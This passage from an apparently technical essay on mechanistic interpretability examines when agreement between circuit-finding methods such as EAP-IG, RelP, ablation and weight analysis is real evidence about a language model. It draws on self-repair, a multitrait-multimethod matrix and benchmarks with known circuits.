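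The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 are as arbitrary as Landis and Koch's bands, so the plan should justify them by the consequences of a mistake. A researcher who uses attribution patching to shortlist heads for activation patching can accept a low standard, because the second step will expose wrongly included heads. Someone who plans to skip activation patching needs a much higher standard.

A researcher can safely examine each method's agreement with itself early, because this does not reveal how well the two methods agree. The researcher can therefore use a pilot run to determine how many prompts the comparison needs. If the researcher also uses the pilot prompts to choose k, the final comparison should exclude them.

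## What agreement between methods shows about the model

Suppose two methods agree far more than shuffled scores would, and nearly as well as each agrees with itself on fresh prompts. It is tempting to conclude that the components they both select are the ones the model really uses. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The methods measure the same quantity.
- Their errors are independent.
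- Nothing except real structure in the model would make them agree this well.

### Whether the methods measure the same quantity

Ablation and weight analysis often measure different things, so they can disagree about a head without either being wrong. An ablation score is the change in the output when a head is removed, while the copying score from the first section describes what a head would do to a word if it attended to that word. A head can have a copying score close to 1 but never attend to a name in the prompts tested, so removing it changes nothing. Another head may have a large effect on the output because it affects where later heads attend, yet have a copying score near zero.

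Scores for the inputs of a prediction model have the same problem. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, compare several families of such scores and point out that they measure different things, so their rankings may differ. Their own score measures the information that an input adds to what closely related inputs already provide. If two inputs are exact copies, both get zero, while a score for the information each input carries on its own could rate both highly. Similarly, if two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone may change nothing.

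When two methods measure different things, disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is wrong. Agreement still supports a more specific claim than either method could alone. For example, if an attention head has a high copying score and a large ablation effect, it can copy words and the model depends on that head.

Even two gradient methods can estimate different effects. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. Relevance patching (RelP), as Li and Subramani set it up, takes the slope at the corrupted prompt and estimates the effect of patching a clean activation into the corrupted run. The direction of patching can matter, as it may have for head L1H3 in Rai and Ganguly's classifier. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when it computes slopes, so its scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, which EAP-IG's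 scores include.

### Whether the errors are independent

An example shows why independence matters. Suppose 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads make up the true circuit. Methods A and B each select 20 heads, of which 16 are in the circuit and four are not. The table gives the average result for three ways their mistakes could be related.

| Mistakes | Shared heads | Kappa | Shared heads that are right |
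| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 12.9 | 0.59 | 99% |
| Two of the four wrong heads always the same | 14.8 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Identical circuits | 20 | 1.00 | 80% |

As the two methods' mistakes become more alike, kappa rises, but the heads that both methods select become less likely to be correct. If the mistakes are independent, keeping only these shared heads raises the proportion of correct ones from 80% to 99%. When both methods find the same circuit, the second adds no information. A high kappa is therefore good evidence only if there is a separate reason to think the mistakes are unrelated.

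Agreement between methods that share calculations may show little about the model. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods that score the words of a text by their importance to a classifier's decision. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.39 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, had a mean tau of 0.11 to 0.29. Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, so the higher values may reflect only the shared calculation.

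Very different calculations can also share an error. Self-repair is the tendency of the rest of a network to compensate when a researcher removes or weakens one part. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside an attention head. The head scores each position in the text, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores.

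A gradient method has the same flaw. The slope of the output with respect to a position's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the output, or 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Both methods therefore underestimate the importance of every component that helps to set these attention scores. Edin and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset. Removing the two largest attention scores together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. They measured the effect within the attention layer, so the result does not include compensation by other components.

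Two methods can thus agree on a low score for a component that matters. In the constructed example, each method misses four of the 20 true heads. If the misses are independent, the two methods have fewer than one missed head in common on average, compared with all four if self-repair hides the same heads from both.

### Other reasons for agreement

Even if their errors are independent, two methods may agree because both sets of scores vary with layer depth, as explained earlier. The architecture may also make certain components score highly under any method, whatever the model has learned. A researcher can check this by running both methods on a copy of the model with random weights. If the methods agree almost as well on this copy as on the trained model, most of their agreement comes from the architecture. Mechanistic Validity calls for this kind of untrained baseline for other interpretability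 scores, citing a proof that one very flexible test gets nearly perfect results on untrained models.

The methods may also agree on components that the model needs for almost every task. These components are important, but finding them doesn't explain how the model does this particular task.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, from 1959, addresses this problem. In psychology, the traits might be anxiety and sociability, and the methods a questionnaire and an observer's ratings. In Mechanistic Validity's version, the traits are circuits for different tasks and the methods are ways of finding them. The researcher runs every method on every task and compares every pair of results. Two methods and two tasks give four circuits and six comparisons:

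- *Same task, different methods* (two comparisons). These should agree most.
- *Same method, different tasks* (two comparisons). High agreement here can mean that the method favours certain components whatever the task.
- *Different task and different method* (two comparisons). These should agree least and provide the noise floor.

Mechanistic Validity requires all three kinds to be in strict order, but good methods shouldn't be expected to meet the lower half of that requirement, which is that circuits for different tasks overlap more when they come from one method than from two. If neither method had a bias of its own, the two overlaps would be equal apart from noise. The gap between them is better read as an estimate of method bias, since real similarity between tasks raises both.

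### The matrix for Li and Subramani's circuits

Li and Subramani's study covers enough tasks and methods to fill most of the matrix. Its six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3 4B. Li and Subramani scored components on 1,000 prompts per task and tested the circuits on 200 others.

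The mean rho of 0.36 between the two methods is an average of correlations on single prompts. The values ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 in the Llama models and from 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models. Even in the Llama models, where the scores agreed better, the two methods' circuits for a task had a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.45.

The next table arranges the average circuit overlaps as in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. The kappas are rough conversions that assume each circuit contains 10% of the components.

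| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Approximate kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Different tasks, both RelP | about 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Different tasks, EAP-IG and RelP | no published value | |

EAP-IG fails the requirement that circuits for the same task agree most, as the first section noted, and so does RelP.

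Much of the difference is in which type of component each method selects. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists entirely of MLP blocks, while 39% of the RelP circuit is attention heads. For indirect object identification, heads make up 5% of the EAP-IG circuit and 81% of the RelP circuit. Comparing the heads separately would normally help, but at this cut-off EAP-IG selects too few heads in Gemma for a useful comparison.

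Despite this ordering, some of the 0.56 may reflect components that the tasks share rather than method bias. Some of the tasks are closely related, and the component circuits for the two ARC sets overlap by 0.76 to 0.96. Li and Subramani also removed each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, so the components that EAP-IG selects for one task also matter for the others. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

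This evidence is weaker when a circuit contains most of a model's MLP blocks, because removing them would probably hurt performance on any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28. The control is meant to be a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, but here no MLP blocks are left for it. On average, removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the control did, by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP circuits, the extra loss was 11%. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from the shortage of MLP blocks for the control, so it may overstate the advantage of EAP-IG.

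The result also depends on the unit of analysis. When Li and Subramani repeated the comparison with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.16, but the average overlap between tasks was at most 0.12 in any model. The overlap between methods therefore still exceeds the overlap between tasks, as required, but narrowly. Removing a task's own EAP-IG neurons also reduced performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but mostly different neurons within it.

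The value missing from the table, the overlap between an EAP-IG circuit for one task and a RelP circuit for another, affects how to interpret the 0.23. If that overlap were 0.20, almost none of the agreement between the methods would be specific to a task, but if it were 0.05, most of the agreement would be. In the published results for Gemma 2, EAP-IG selected identical circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification, so RelP's circuit for either task must overlap equally with EAP-IG's circuits for both. The agreement between the methods on these two tasks therefore can't be specific to one of them.

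### The dispute over agreement as an evaluation

Researchers who explain text classifiers have long disagreed about whether a new method should have to match established ones. The dispute began with attention weights, which show how much a model attends to each word and seem to explain its decisions. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with two other measures of a word's importance: the word's input multiplied by its gradient, and the change in output when the word is removed. The correlations were weak, so Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers later cited higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

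Neely and colleagues object that no existing method has been validated as a standard for judging the others. In their DistilBERT results, attention weights combined across layers had an average tau of 0.22 with DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, over five datasets, compared with 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for LIME. If agreement with DeepLIFT were the test, attention would do better than two methods designed to explain decisions. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition for the use in question.

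The objection is convincing for DistilBERT, where the established methods mostly disagree with one another. It is weaker for Jain and Wallace's LSTM, where Neely and colleagues found substantially more agreement. One of Jain and Wallace's two measures was also the effect of removing a word from the input, and failing to match a measured effect is more serious than failing to match another approximation. Human intuition is a doubtful replacement because an explanation can seem sensible even when the classifier relied on something else.

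In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) use six methods to score the electrodes in models that classify electrical recordings from the scalp, then average the Spearman correlations between the methods. They interpret a high average as a sign of robustness, since the conclusions then don't depend on the choice of method. Sengupta and colleagues (2026) hold that different scores measure different things and are not interchangeable. Their paper is about a new score, not about agreement as a test, but their view implies that two methods can correlate weakly without either being wrong, and that a high correlation doesn't prove either ranking correct.

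Ma and Wang's reading is reasonable if "robust" means only that these six methods give similar results. They also mask each electrode, measure the change in the model's output, and correlate the changes with each method's scores. For the CBraMod model on recordings from healthy people, five methods each had an average correlation of about 0.70 with the other methods, and their scores correlated with the masking results at 0.95 or higher. The sixth, Grad-CAM, had an average correlation of −0.36 with the other methods and a correlation of −0.34 with the masking results, so low agreement correctly identified the method that failed the masking test.

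Agreement between methods was less useful for picking the best method. For the same recordings in another model, EEGMamba, Occlusion matched the masking results best (0.91), but three methods with similar agreement scores matched them less well (0.79 to 0.84). Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it also masks parts of the input.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Mechanistic Validity reports a Jaccard index of approximately zero between two circuits for subject-verb agreement, one from weight analysis and one from attribution patching. The project treats this as one of its most informative findings and offers three possible explanations. First, one of the methods may be flawed. Second, the methods may detect different real properties. Weight analysis could be finding components that have the right structure but don't affect the output, while attribution patching finds components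 that affect the output but lack that structure. Third, "the subject-verb agreement circuit" may be too vague a description, so the methods track different things under one name.

The page doesn't give the circuits' sizes or members, so a reader can't choose between these explanations. Two unrelated methods would also produce an index near zero when the circuits are small, so such an index does not show that the methods contradict each other.

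The best place to start is a list of the components that only one method selected, with each component's type, layer and score under both methods. In the Gemma 2 2B example, the list would show that one method selected MLP blocks and the other mostly heads. If the weight analysis covers only heads and the other circuit contains only MLP blocks, the overlap must be zero.

The next step is to give the methods the same prompts, metric, replacement activation and patching direction, and to have them all score either components or connections. Differences in these settings can change a score. For example, a head that only signals that the next word should be a name can matter under zero ablation but score zero under patching, because it sends the same signal on both prompts. Changing one setting at a time shows which one causes the disagreement.

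If the methods still disagree, self-repair may be the reason. Edin and colleagues review two other forms of self-repair that involve several components. Some heads suppress a signal from earlier layers, and suppress less when that signal is removed. Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, can also amplify what remains after a removal. Weight analysis may then rate a head highly even though removing it has little effect.

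Removing heads in pairs can reveal self-repair, in which one head makes up for the loss of another. In a constructed example, removing head X or head Y alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1.2. The extra drop of 1.0 suggests that each head can stand in for the other. The search can start with the heads that the methods disagree on. If two 20-head circuits share 12 heads, 16 heads are in dispute, and they form 120 pairs. A backup head might be outside both circuits, however, and pairing the 16 with every other head in a 144-head model takes 2,168 tests. A metric that responds unevenly to damage could also produce an extra drop, so the drop doesn't prove self-repair.

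### Different circuits for one computation

Two circuits can also differ in ways that don't affect the computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control that followed the natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of the five Pythia models, which produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

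The circuits from different bands contained different connections, but connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on words from the other bands. In every model larger than Pythia-70M, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. They use the term "phantom specialization" for the misleading appearance that the model processes rare and common words in separate ways.

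To check that the test could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test correctly detected the difference. For the main result, the test could miss accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not examine specialization within components or at particular positions in the text.

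The study varied the prompts, not the method, so it only indirectly explains disagreements like the one between EAP-IG and RelP. But it suggests a useful check, which is to run the faithfulness test on only the components that two circuits share. If the shared components reproduce most of the behaviour, the methods disagree about parts the model can do without. If they don't, either the methods disagree about something essential or the two circuits are different routes to the same answer. Comparing the full circuits' results on the same prompts, as with the kappa over test examples, helps to tell these cases apart.

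The check has to keep exactly what the methods selected. For circuits made of connections, some evaluations instead keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Tests that agreement cannot replace

Two methods can select the same circuit and both be wrong, so at least one test has to compare the circuit with the model itself. This test should use new prompts. Mechanistic Validity describes selecting and evaluating a circuit on the same prompts as the most common reliability failure in current research. Selection favours components that do well on those prompts, which makes the circuit look better than it is.

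MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, provides separate prompts for finding circuits, tuning methods and testing. Its private test set for indirect object identification uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, and researchers submit their circuits without seeing it. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten maximum circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results into an area under or around the curve, so the score doesn't depend on picking a favourable size. The sentence templates in the private set are largely the same as in the public data, so a claim about the behaviour in general also needs to be tested on prompts with different wording.

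Some random circuits in Rai and Ganguly's classifier did at least as well on such a test as the proposed circuit, so passing it does not prove that a circuit is the only one or the right one. Checking the selected components directly requires a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform indirect object identification with a specified circuit. They scored methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it.

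Mechanistic Validity warns that AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is small. Suppose a known circuit contains 12 of 144 heads, and a method ranks 13 other heads first and the 12 correct ones immediately after. The AUROC is 0.90, but a circuit made of the 12 top-ranked heads contains no correct heads. Reports should therefore give the fraction of correct components at the intended circuit size alongside AUROC.

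Researchers can also test the argument from agreement on a model with a known circuit. They run both methods and compare the proportion of correct components among those both methods select with the proportion in each method's full selection. If the shared components are correct much more often, as in the first row of the constructed table, agreement between these two methods is informative. If they are correct no more often, the methods are making the same mistakes. A model trained to contain a particular circuit may have less redundancy and self-repair than an ordinary language model, so good results on it may not carry over. Bad results are more likely to carry over, because methods that make the same mistakes on a simple known circuit are unlikely to make independent errors on a more complicated one.
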